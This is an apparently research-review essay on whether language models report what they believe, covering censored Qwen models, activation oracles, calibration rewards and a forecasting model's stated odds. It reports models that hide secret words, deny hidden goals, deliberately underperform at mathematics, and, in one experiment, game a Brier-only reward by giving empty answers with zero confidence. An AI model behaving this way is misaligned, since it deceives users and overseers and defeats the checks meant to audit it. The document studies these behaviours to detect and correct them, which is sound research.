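Some of these methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship, without making the model more honest in general. Adding random chat exchanges to the prompt and fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and replies also helped. The document method asks the model to write what an unbiased AI would say, so success shows that the model has the facts but not that it believes them.

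The models' judgements of their own answers are better evidence of what they believe. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B one of its own answers as if another model had written it, Qwen detected 81 per cent of the false answers and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the true ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on true and false answers, was 86 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Probes trained on simple factual statements reached 71 and 83 per cent, which suggests that the models internally represent whether what they have just written is false.

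When the researchers instead asked each model whether its own last reply contained inaccurate or biased statements, balanced accuracy fell to 75 per cent for Qwen3-32B and to 34 per cent for the smaller model, which is well below chance. The smaller model reported errors in only 21 per cent of its false answers but in 52 per cent of its true ones, although the second figure rests on few answers. The two questions named different authors but also differed in wording, so authorship may not explain the whole drop. Still, a model may be able to recognise a false statement but fail to report having made it.

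These results fit the case of learnable errors, in which training rewards an answer that the model does not believe. They do not show that rewarding correct answers has the same effect, since censorship training rewards specific false answers. The researchers also had no copies of the models from before the censorship training, so they could not measure what that training changed.

### Whether false answers spread

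A model that learns to say false things about one subject might become dishonest about others. Experiments published in July 2026 tested this with Qwen2.5-32B, which had to infer the gender of blog authors from 400 posts. The model reasoned at length and got 29 per cent wrong. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on its correct answers and another on its wrong ones. They also made a version that kept the reasoning and reversed only the final answer. They tested the copies on other material, including the 90 censored questions.

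Training on false answers had almost the same effect as training on true ones. On the censored questions, both reduced the share of official Chinese framing by about 14 percentage points, and the pattern was similar in Gemma 3 27B. But a model that is mistaken about an author learns nothing about lying from such examples, so the researchers looked for false answers that conflicted with the model's own information. They selected 34 persuasive wrong answers, and a probe recovered the author's true gender in 74 per cent of them. Training on these answers increased official framing on the censored questions but had no effect on a test of lying under pressure.

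This is some evidence against the fear that every false answer in the training data makes a model a little more deceptive. It is weaker evidence about training that rewards concealment, because nothing in this training depended on keeping a secret over time or on whether anyone was deceived. The probe shows that the information was present, but not that the model believed it, and 34 examples is a small sample. Other experiments have found that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. Still, a model can misreport one of its states without being dishonest in general, as the censored models seem to do.

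### Telling the model who is grading

In evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues proposed in August 2026, developers accept that feedback has errors. They add to each training prompt a description of the evaluator behind the feedback, including the evaluator's weaknesses, and then train as usual. When they use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model has learned how the preferred answer changes with the evaluator and can extend that pattern to the better one.

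In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts written from four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt included a label naming the position. They then tested the model with a new label, "UNBIASED", and asked for texts on the same topics from opposing sides. An automated judge rated 64.8 per cent of the pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without labels. Training with shuffled labels gave 49.4 per cent, so extra words in the prompt do not explain the gain. But the model had scored 82.0 per cent before fine-tuning, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The judge belonged to the same model family as the model that wrote the training texts, which may have affected its ratings.

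In the addition experiment, training with the labels gave 73.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.5 per cent without them. When the researchers described a more suggestible evaluator, the model approved more wrong answers. It resembles a quirky model, with the description of the evaluator in place of the names Alice and Bob. The model keeps the flawed behaviour and shows it when a prompt describes a flawed evaluator.

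The method leaves it unclear whether a model is a direct translator or a simulator. Suppose some graders judge the diamond by eye and others use a magnifying glass, and each prompt states which method the grader uses. When told that the grader cannot be fooled, a model might report what is really on the pedestal, as a direct translator would, or what the best-equipped grader would conclude, as a simulator would.

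The labels could still make honesty more likely, because they explain the graders' errors and so reduce the advantage of imitating them. To test this, researchers would need questions whose answers they know but that even the best evaluator in training gets wrong, and neither experiment had any.

### Models that read activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles from copies of the models they wanted to examine. An oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text is positive in tone. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector v from the examined model to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

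h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle answers without seeing the text that the other model was processing. It is trained on about a million examples. In most, it predicts the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. In others, it answers questions about a model's instructions or yes-or-no questions about a text. Every example has a known answer, so the oracle is trained to be correct, like the reporter in the diamond example.

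The researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. Given activations from prompts that asked for the word directly, an oracle named it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool for reading activations. In a stricter test, the researchers taught models the tastes of 100 invented people, then collected activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. The oracles had trained on the original models, so their training could not have supplied these facts. Oracles for open-weight models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time.

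### Reading or guessing

A reader trained to give correct answers may learn to guess them. It could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text alone, or it could rely on facts stored in its own weights. In either case, a correct answer would not reveal what the examined model believes.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that some popular tests cannot rule this out. They asked factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A trained reader with access to Llama 3.1's activations answered 64 per cent correctly on average, and so did the same model given only the text. For Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, the average was 61 per cent with activations and 68 per cent with the text alone. When the reader had knowledge that the examined model lacked, it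 often used that knowledge to answer.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the objection more directly. They gave Qwen3-32B either a complete problem or one with essential information missing, then inserted the same neutral words into its reasoning in both versions. An oracle reading the activations at those words should have detected the difference, but it gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. When the oracle was asked which number the model was about to produce in an arithmetic problem, it kept answering 10 or 12, regardless of the correct result.

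They also tried oracles on the censored models. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine trials when given activations, and in seven when given none. It was itself a version of Qwen and already knew the censored facts, and its training seems to have weakened its own censorship. The numbers are small, but they show that an oracle can appear to expose a secret without reading it from the model's activations.

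Guessing does not explain every success. Jakkli and colleagues added a faint "pirate" vector to a model's activations, and the oracle began to mention the sea and adventure while the model's own text still looked normal. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of a related kind of reader on three copies of a model, each hiding a different word. The reader gave a different answer for each copy even though all three processed identical text, so the text alone could not have produced the answers. Some poor results come from the scoring. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "no" to everything. On one test for flattery, an oracle's answers were right only half the time, but its probabilities for "yes" ranked the cases well, with a score of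 0.83.

A correct answer from an oracle is weak evidence that it read the activations, unless researchers also check its answer without them or ask for something it couldn't get from the text or its own knowledge. Better training can make guessing less useful. Bauer and colleagues had another model cut a chain of thought in two and write questions about the second half that are hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle then had to answer from the activations of the first half. This was the most useful of several changes that together raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

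*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to read an activation and another to answer questions about it. The reader reconstructs a text from the activation without access to the question, and the second model answers from that text alone. People can inspect the text, and the reader cannot tailor it to the question. On activations from Llama 3.1, this raised the average score to 0.61, from 0.49 for the best earlier reader. But the method rewards recovering the original input, so it can reduce invented details without revealing a belief that the model being studied holds but the input does not mention.

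Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking oracles for a numerical confidence gave no useful signal of their reliability. Agreement among repeated answers worked much better. In a secret-word test by Bauer and colleagues, single answers were correct 47 per cent of the time. When at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened in only about a fifth of cases, the answer was correct 94 per cent of the time.

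### What an oracle learns to leave out

Repeated sampling cannot correct an oracle that always omits the same thing. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on versions of Qwen3-8B that were hiding a word. On the models that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, the oracle trained on a model with the same secret did worst, although an auditor might expect it to specialise in that secret. It recovered the exact word in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 94 per cent for one trained on the original model. A probe could still find the word inside the worst oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but was lost before it answered.

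In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues reported the same effect for models with a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines. An oracle trained on the Italian-food model usually missed that preference in related models but detected the submarine fixation, and the reverse held for an oracle trained on the submarine model. They suggest that the oracle learns to ignore whatever is present in every training example. The correct answers depend on what changes from one text to the next, not on the constant preference, so mentioning the preference would only lower the oracle's reward.

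The oracle might instead omit the hidden words because it inherits the examined model's reluctance to say them. That does not fit the Italian-food case, where the model had learned to favour the subject, not to keep it secret. If the explanation by Fornasiere and colleagues is right, rewarding correct answers taught these oracles to leave out part of what they represent, even though no one had rewarded them for concealing anything.

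Auditors can avoid the blind spot by training the oracle on an earlier version of the model, from before it acquired the behaviour. If the behaviour emerged in pre-training, there may be no such version. Even an oracle trained on an unaffected model can miss many lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a test on eight models that denied having hidden goals. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest answers, the oracle detected between 13 and 99 per cent of the lies in seven of the models, but only 18 of 282 (6 per cent) in the eighth, which deliberately underperformed at mathematics.

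## Confidence trained on whether answers were right

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp got no useful signal when they asked activation oracles to state their confidence. This is unsurprising, since the oracles' training rewarded correct answers and never scored stated confidence. Most language models learn in much the same way. But developers can train stated confidence on questions with known answers, by comparing it with how often the model was right. Whether the resulting number describes the model depends on what "confidence" means.

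### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They compare language models that guess like this to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a one in ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by writing "I don't know". If a grader awards only 1 or 0, and gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

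Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its marking guide may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details. Developers compete on such benchmarks, and outcome-based reinforcement learning also commonly gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this scoring, a model that answers "I don't know" when unsure will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

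A guess can still be honest if it is the answer the model rates most probable. But right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for expressing doubt, and if the grader treats a hedged answer as an abstention, the model loses points for hedging.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points at 75 per cent (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at 90 per cent. A model that maximises this score reveals whether its confidence is above the threshold, but not by how much.

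Some tests already penalise wrong answers, including AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 50 per cent would mean it got 20 of the other 40 wrong, and a rate of 5 per cent would mean it got two wrong.

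A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 per cent. On the main score, which penalises wrong guesses, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. None of these figures measures how sure a model was when it guessed.

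### Calibration before and after training

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. To measure this, researchers usually sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

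Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Yona and colleagues describe a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and states 60 per cent confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the errors. The usual measure of discrimination is the ranking score that Mallen and colleagues used for probes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

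Pre-training encourages calibration. If a model gives too much probability to the statements it rates as most likely, scaling those probabilities down a little would improve its score for predicting text. Training that has reached its best score should therefore have removed the error. Kalai and colleagues show that one simple measure of miscalibration equals the slope of the training loss with respect to such a scaling. The argument covers only one cut-off between likely and unlikely statements, so it doesn't guarantee a low calibration error at every level of confidence.

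In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pre-trained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training made its calibration worse. OpenAI measured this from the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, so the change was in the model's confidence itself. The result does not show that GPT-4 misdescribed that confidence in words. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), standard post-training still harms calibration even when accuracy improves, because developers optimise what they measure and generally do not measure calibration.

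Calibration seems to depend on the kind of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the pre-trained Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on example replies and another trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Pre-training and fine-tuning on example replies both use a score that rewards accurate probabilities, but preference training does not. A preferred reply is not necessarily a correct one, however, so neither this comparison nor the GPT-4 result shows what rewarding correct answers does by itself.

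Part of the overconfidence may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in this format, so they could not separate the format's effect from that of the training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Similarly, the censored Qwen models detected false answers better when told that another model had written them.

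### A score that is best at the true odds

Developers can reward a model for stating its chance of being right, without knowing that chance themselves. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the answer turns out to be right and q² if it is wrong. The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

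The model's stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability, which makes the score a proper scoring rule.

The squares are essential. Without them, the loss would be the distance between q and the outcome, and its expected value would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q. For an answer with a 40 per cent chance of being right, this is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 0. The model would therefore minimise its expected loss by reporting a zero per cent chance of being right.

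A language model states its confidence by generating a token such as "80", so the scoring rule has to apply to token probabilities. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the probability wᵢ that the model gives to each whole number i from 0 to 100, and use the loss Σᵢ wᵢ(y − i/100)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right, p. This is because the expected loss is a weighted average of (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest term. If the true chance is 66.7 per cent, the model does best by always saying "67".

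The researchers trained three open models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On new questions from the same set, the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.48 to 0.04 and that of Ministral-8B from 0.68 to 0.10. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.42, and its calibration error on school mathematics stayed at 0.13. The theorem identifies the best policy but does not show that training will find it, so these weaker results do not contradict it.

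### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

ConfTuner trains only the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train the answer and the confidence together in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence q. Its reward is y − (q − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and (q − y)² is the Brier loss.

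Under this reward, a model can't gain by choosing a worse answer whose correctness is easier to predict. Substituting the expected Brier loss gives an expected reward of p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². For any answer, the best confidence is again q = p, and the expected reward is then p². An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right gets 0.36 on average, and one with a 20 per cent chance gets 0.04, so the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be right.

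The point for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier loss alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training with this loss alone, it stopped giving its best guess and learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its stated confidence was correct, with a calibration error of 0, but its accuracy was also 0.

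Some proper scoring rules can cause the same problem even when the reward includes a point for correctness. The logarithmic score's penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh that point. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right then scores about −0.31 on average, even when the model states exactly 30 per cent, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. When the task was to predict the next of several random draws from five options, a model trained with the logarithmic score chose an invalid option almost every time. With the Brier score, the model made real predictions and got 34.4 per cent right. The incentive does not always produce this behaviour, as the model trained with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA did not collapse into giving deliberately wrong answers.

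For their main experiment, the researchers trained models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the training data would include questions the models could not reliably answer. The table shows calibration errors for three starting models, on the full HotpotQA questions and averaged over six other datasets.

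| Starting model and test | Before | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-2-7B, other tasks | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, other tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Their figures support this for Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar tasks, where its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The error also rose after training on mathematics. For the other two models, the error on unfamiliar tasks hardly changed. On HotpotQA, rewarding correctness reduced the error of two models, though this does not mean that they described themselves better. Qwen2.5-7B's error fell because its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent while it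 still stated a confidence of over 90 per cent in almost every answer. Its discrimination fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

During training for correctness, the model was never asked to state its confidence. The researchers obtained a confidence by adding a sentence to the end of the model's output and letting the model fill in the number. The poor result may therefore show that the model never learned to report its confidence, rather than that training made previously accurate reports less accurate.

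RLCR raised Qwen2.5-7B's discrimination on HotpotQA to 0.69 with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1 per cent, compared with 63.0 for training on correctness alone). In the mathematics experiment, RLCR's calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for correctness alone, and accuracy was again nearly the same. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

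On unfamiliar tasks, the RLCR model still had calibration errors of about 0.2, and its confidences in rival answers to the same question often added up to more than 100 per cent. Calibration error can also hide the difference between the methods. The correctness-only model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it stated a confidence between 85 and 100 per cent on every dataset, and all the methods got about 90 per cent of CommonsenseQA answers right.

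### Nineteen answers out of twenty

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still poorly describe how consistently it answers. Suppose a model gives the same answer in 19 of 20 samples, and that on questions where it is this consistent, it is right 40 per cent of the time. Stating 40 per cent gives an expected Brier loss of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, while stating 95 per cent, its actual consistency, gives 0.24 + (0.95 − 0.40)², or about 0.54.

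Yona and colleagues define intrinsic confidence in an answer as one minus the share of repeated samples that contradict it. Here, intrinsic confidence is 95 per cent. For a reply with a single claim, faithfulness is one minus the absolute difference between expressed and intrinsic confidence.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier loss | Faithfulness to consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 0.24 | 0.45 |
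| 95 per cent | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Training on the Brier loss trains the model to output "40 per cent". That figure helps a user decide whether to rely on the answer, but it describes the model's own consistency poorly.

Real models show a similar gap. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sampled 20 answers to each of more than 560,000 training questions and found that models were generally more consistent than correct. The researchers added a small trainable component that outputs a confidence before the model answers, and trained it first on how often the samples agreed with the model's main answer, then on how often the samples were correct.

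The difference between the two targets depended on the questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, agreement among samples distinguished right from wrong answers with a score of 0.90, and a version trained on correctness scored 0.89. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which has multi-step questions, agreement scored only 0.55, while the version trained on correctness scored 0.84. The model often repeated the same wrong answer, and the number of repetitions barely indicated whether an answer was wrong.

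Learning to report consistency nevertheless made it easier to learn to report correctness. With 1,000 marked questions, training on correctness alone gave an average score of 0.73 on the five datasets used in training. Training on consistency first raised this to 0.84, close to the 0.86 reached with all the marked questions. The researchers scored every version on correctness, so the results do not show how well the component still tracked consistency after it was trained on correctness.

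### The case for faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues argue that developers should train models to match their words to their intrinsic uncertainty. They start from evidence that confidence signals only partly distinguish right from wrong factual answers, usually scoring between 0.70 and 0.85 in the studies they review. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a score of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent by abstaining, the model would have to discard 52 per cent of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would lose about 390 of the 750 right ones to remove 200 of the 250 wrong ones. The loss would still be about 28 per cent at a score of 0.85, and would become small only at 0.95 or above.

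Better reporting might not close this gap if the information is missing from the model. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that truth probes transfer poorly to new material, and that training models to confess misconduct did not carry over to factual errors. They do not claim to prove that a better signal is impossible. They propose that models give doubtful answers with a suitable hedge. If a calibrated model is 60 per cent sure of each of 100 answers, about 60 will be right. Abstaining from all 100 loses those right answers, whereas hedging keeps them and warns the user that any answer may be wrong.

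They also argue that faithfulness is easier to achieve than factual accuracy, because everything needed to check it is inside the model. A model that is 60 per cent confident only has to detect this and say so, whether or not 60 per cent is the right confidence to have. This matters when people cannot check the answers, as in the diamond example. Developers cannot compute a Brier loss without knowing which answers were right, but they can still sample a model many times and count the contradictions.

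However, a model rewarded for faithfulness could get the full reward by giving the same answer every time and claiming certainty, even if the answer were wrong. Yona and colleagues note that standard post-training already tends to concentrate a model's answers on the most likely ones. If post-training raised a model's agreement with itself from 60 to 95 per cent without teaching it anything about the question, a report of 95 per cent confidence would be faithful to the trained model but would not reflect the pre-trained model's greater uncertainty. Yona and colleagues also say that the pre-trained model often best captures what a model knows, but their definition of faithfulness uses only the current model's samples.

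Current models are far from faithful by either standard. Yona and colleagues tested leading models on a version of the faithfulness score that averages over levels of confidence. The models scored between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. The score is based on the confidence a reader would infer from the wording, so a model might score badly only because it uses words such as "perhaps" differently than readers do.

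In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used this average to predict the model's confidence in other sentences with the same phrase. Within one dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When they applied the averages from one dataset to another, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

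The order of the phrases seemed more stable across datasets for most models, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they removed it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two models distinguished hedged from unhedged statements fairly consistently, but their choice between "perhaps" and "it is likely" conveyed much less.

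### What the model believes

Supporters of the Brier loss can reply that "40 per cent" is also a faithful report. A model that has learned how often it is wrong on such questions may judge that its answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right, even though it would give the same answer again. If a user asked how likely the answer was to be true, it would then be dishonest for the model to say "95 per cent". Similarly, a person may always recall the same date for a battle while knowing that her memory for dates is poor.

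Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that once a model has given an answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being correct is 1 or 0. Any probability in between must reflect the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or computing power. Their reward therefore encourages the model to report its best estimate of its own success, which can also be an internal state.

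The dispute depends on which internal state the confidence is meant to describe. In the example, the model should reply 95 per cent when asked how likely it is to give the same answer again, which is a question about consistency. It should reply 40 per cent when asked how likely the answer is to be right, which is a question about accuracy. A developer who trains only the accuracy estimate and treats it as a measure of consistency will misjudge how consistent the model is. A user who takes the 95 per cent as the chance that the answer is right will trust too many wrong answers.

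Even a well-calibrated "40 per cent" may not come from an estimate of this kind. Someone who knew only how often the model had answered similar questions correctly could give the same figure for all of them. Likewise, the model might have learned to say "40" whenever a question looks like one it tends to get wrong, which would be learned substitution. The result on 2WikiMultihopQA fits both explanations, because the added component may have detected signs of error in the model's activations or only recognised difficult kinds of question.

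Both explanations can produce the same low Brier loss, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. They could compare the model's stated confidence with its other behaviour, for example in the games that Yona and colleagues mention, where a model gains by using its own confidence. If a model says "40 per cent" but stakes as much on the answer as it would at 95 per cent, the figure is probably a learned phrase. Researchers could also compare the stated confidence with a probe's reading of the model's estimate, and even train the stated confidence to match that reading.

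## A forecasting model whose stated odds were worse than its internal estimate

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model that predicts news events. They used a probe to estimate how likely each forecast was to prove right, and its estimates had about half the calibration error of the probabilities the model stated. This suggests that a model can have better information about its chances of being right than it reports, but that depends on what the probe measures.

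### The forecaster and the probe

The company Eternis made the model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, by further training the open model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on the outcomes of events. The questions came from OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 that Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated from news articles in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). A typical question is who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The test questions concern events after Qwen3-8B's release, so its original training text could not contain the answers.

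Each prompt gives the question, some background and usually five passages from news articles. The model reasons, answers in a few words and states a probability that its answer is right. According to the prompt, the reward is the one Damani and colleagues used, minus one point, so the model would do best by stating the true probability. But Sarfati and colleagues do not say what reward Eternis actually used, and it may have counted only the answer.

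To fit the probe, the researchers ran the forecaster once on each training question and had another model judge whether the answer matched what had happened. The probe computes a number z from the forecaster's activations and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). They trained the probe to minimise the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Like the Brier loss, this loss is lowest on average when the probe gives the true probability.

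The researchers tried all 36 layers, seven reading points and three ways of combining the activations of many tokens. They chose layer 21 and a probe that measures which features of the activations rise and fall together over the prompt and the reasoning. It reads the activations late in the reasoning, before the model gives its final answer and probability. The researchers seem to have chosen this probe by its results on the test questions, so its reported performance may be slightly inflated.

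### Forecasts stated at 93 per cent

The forecaster answered each of 302 test questions ten times, for 3,020 runs in total. Its stated probabilities were nearly right below 50 per cent but too high above that. When it stated 75 per cent, only 44 per cent of its answers were right, and when it stated 93 per cent, 70 per cent were right. The table uses an imaginary set of 100 forecasts to show how such gaps add up to an expected calibration error, though the percentages in the last two rows come from the real forecaster.

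| Stated probability | Forecasts | Right | Gap | Gap × share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 55 | 11 (20 per cent) | 0 | 0 |
| 75 per cent | 25 | 11 (44 per cent) | 0.31 | 0.078 |
| 93 per cent | 20 | 14 (70 per cent) | 0.23 | 0.046 |

The last column adds up to a calibration error of about 0.12. Over the 3,020 real runs, the error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. On sports questions, the errors were 0.089 and 0.064, and on questions from Al Jazeera they were 0.178 and 0.140.

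Yet the probe was no better at distinguishing right forecasts from wrong ones. Its ranking score was 0.756, compared with 0.758 for the stated probabilities. The model's highest stated probabilities were too high, but anyone with a record of past results could correct them without looking inside the model, by reading every 93 per cent as 70 and every 75 per cent as 44. The comparison favoured the probe because it was trained on such a record, while the stated probabilities were left uncorrected.

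Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, made a fairer comparison using Qwen3-14B on factual questions, fitting both a probe and a correction for the stated confidence on the quiz set TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, the correction cut the calibration error from 0.178 to 0.013, about as low as the probe's 0.014. The correction did not carry over to three other question sets, where the corrected confidence had an average error of 0.274, while the probe stayed fairly accurate at 0.062. This is stronger evidence of useful internal information than the forecasting result.

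### Readings during the reasoning

The probe does not need a finished answer, so researchers can use it at any point. Probes applied only to the prompt distinguished right from wrong forecasts with a score of about 0.76, so most of the information was present before the reasoning began.

A larger forecaster from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, behaved consistently with this. When the researchers made it answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer to 67 per cent of the test questions. Reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. The probabilities it stated with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90. The model had therefore mostly settled both its forecast and its confidence before it started to reason.

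The researchers also removed news articles from the smaller forecaster's prompts, one at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the average stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs. The output of a similar probe on layer 20 still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5 per cent of these 107 cases. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector for this reason. But removing an article changes the activations as well as the forecast, so the probe's output and the forecast can move together even if the model never uses the information the probe reads.

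### Whose estimate the probe reads

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". This would follow if the probe read an estimate the model itself makes. But the researchers trained the probe to predict correctness, and it may combine clues that the model never combines. Similarly, a cardiologist can estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack from a scan even if the patient, who says he feels fine, has no estimate of his own to misreport.

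The prompts contained at least one strong clue to whether the forecaster would be right. When the news passages mentioned the right answer, it was right 86 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 33 per cent when they did not. A probe could do well by detecting whether the passages offer an obvious candidate. The model would then have the information needed for a good estimate without forming one, and its overconfidence would not misreport an internal confidence.

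Researchers could test this by altering the activations that the probe reads and checking whether the model states a different probability or becomes less willing to bet on its answer. Sarfati and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Why the signal and the stated number diverge

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation. A model's activations at one layer are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They looked for the direction this point moves as the model's accuracy rises, and the direction it moves as the model's stated confidence rises.

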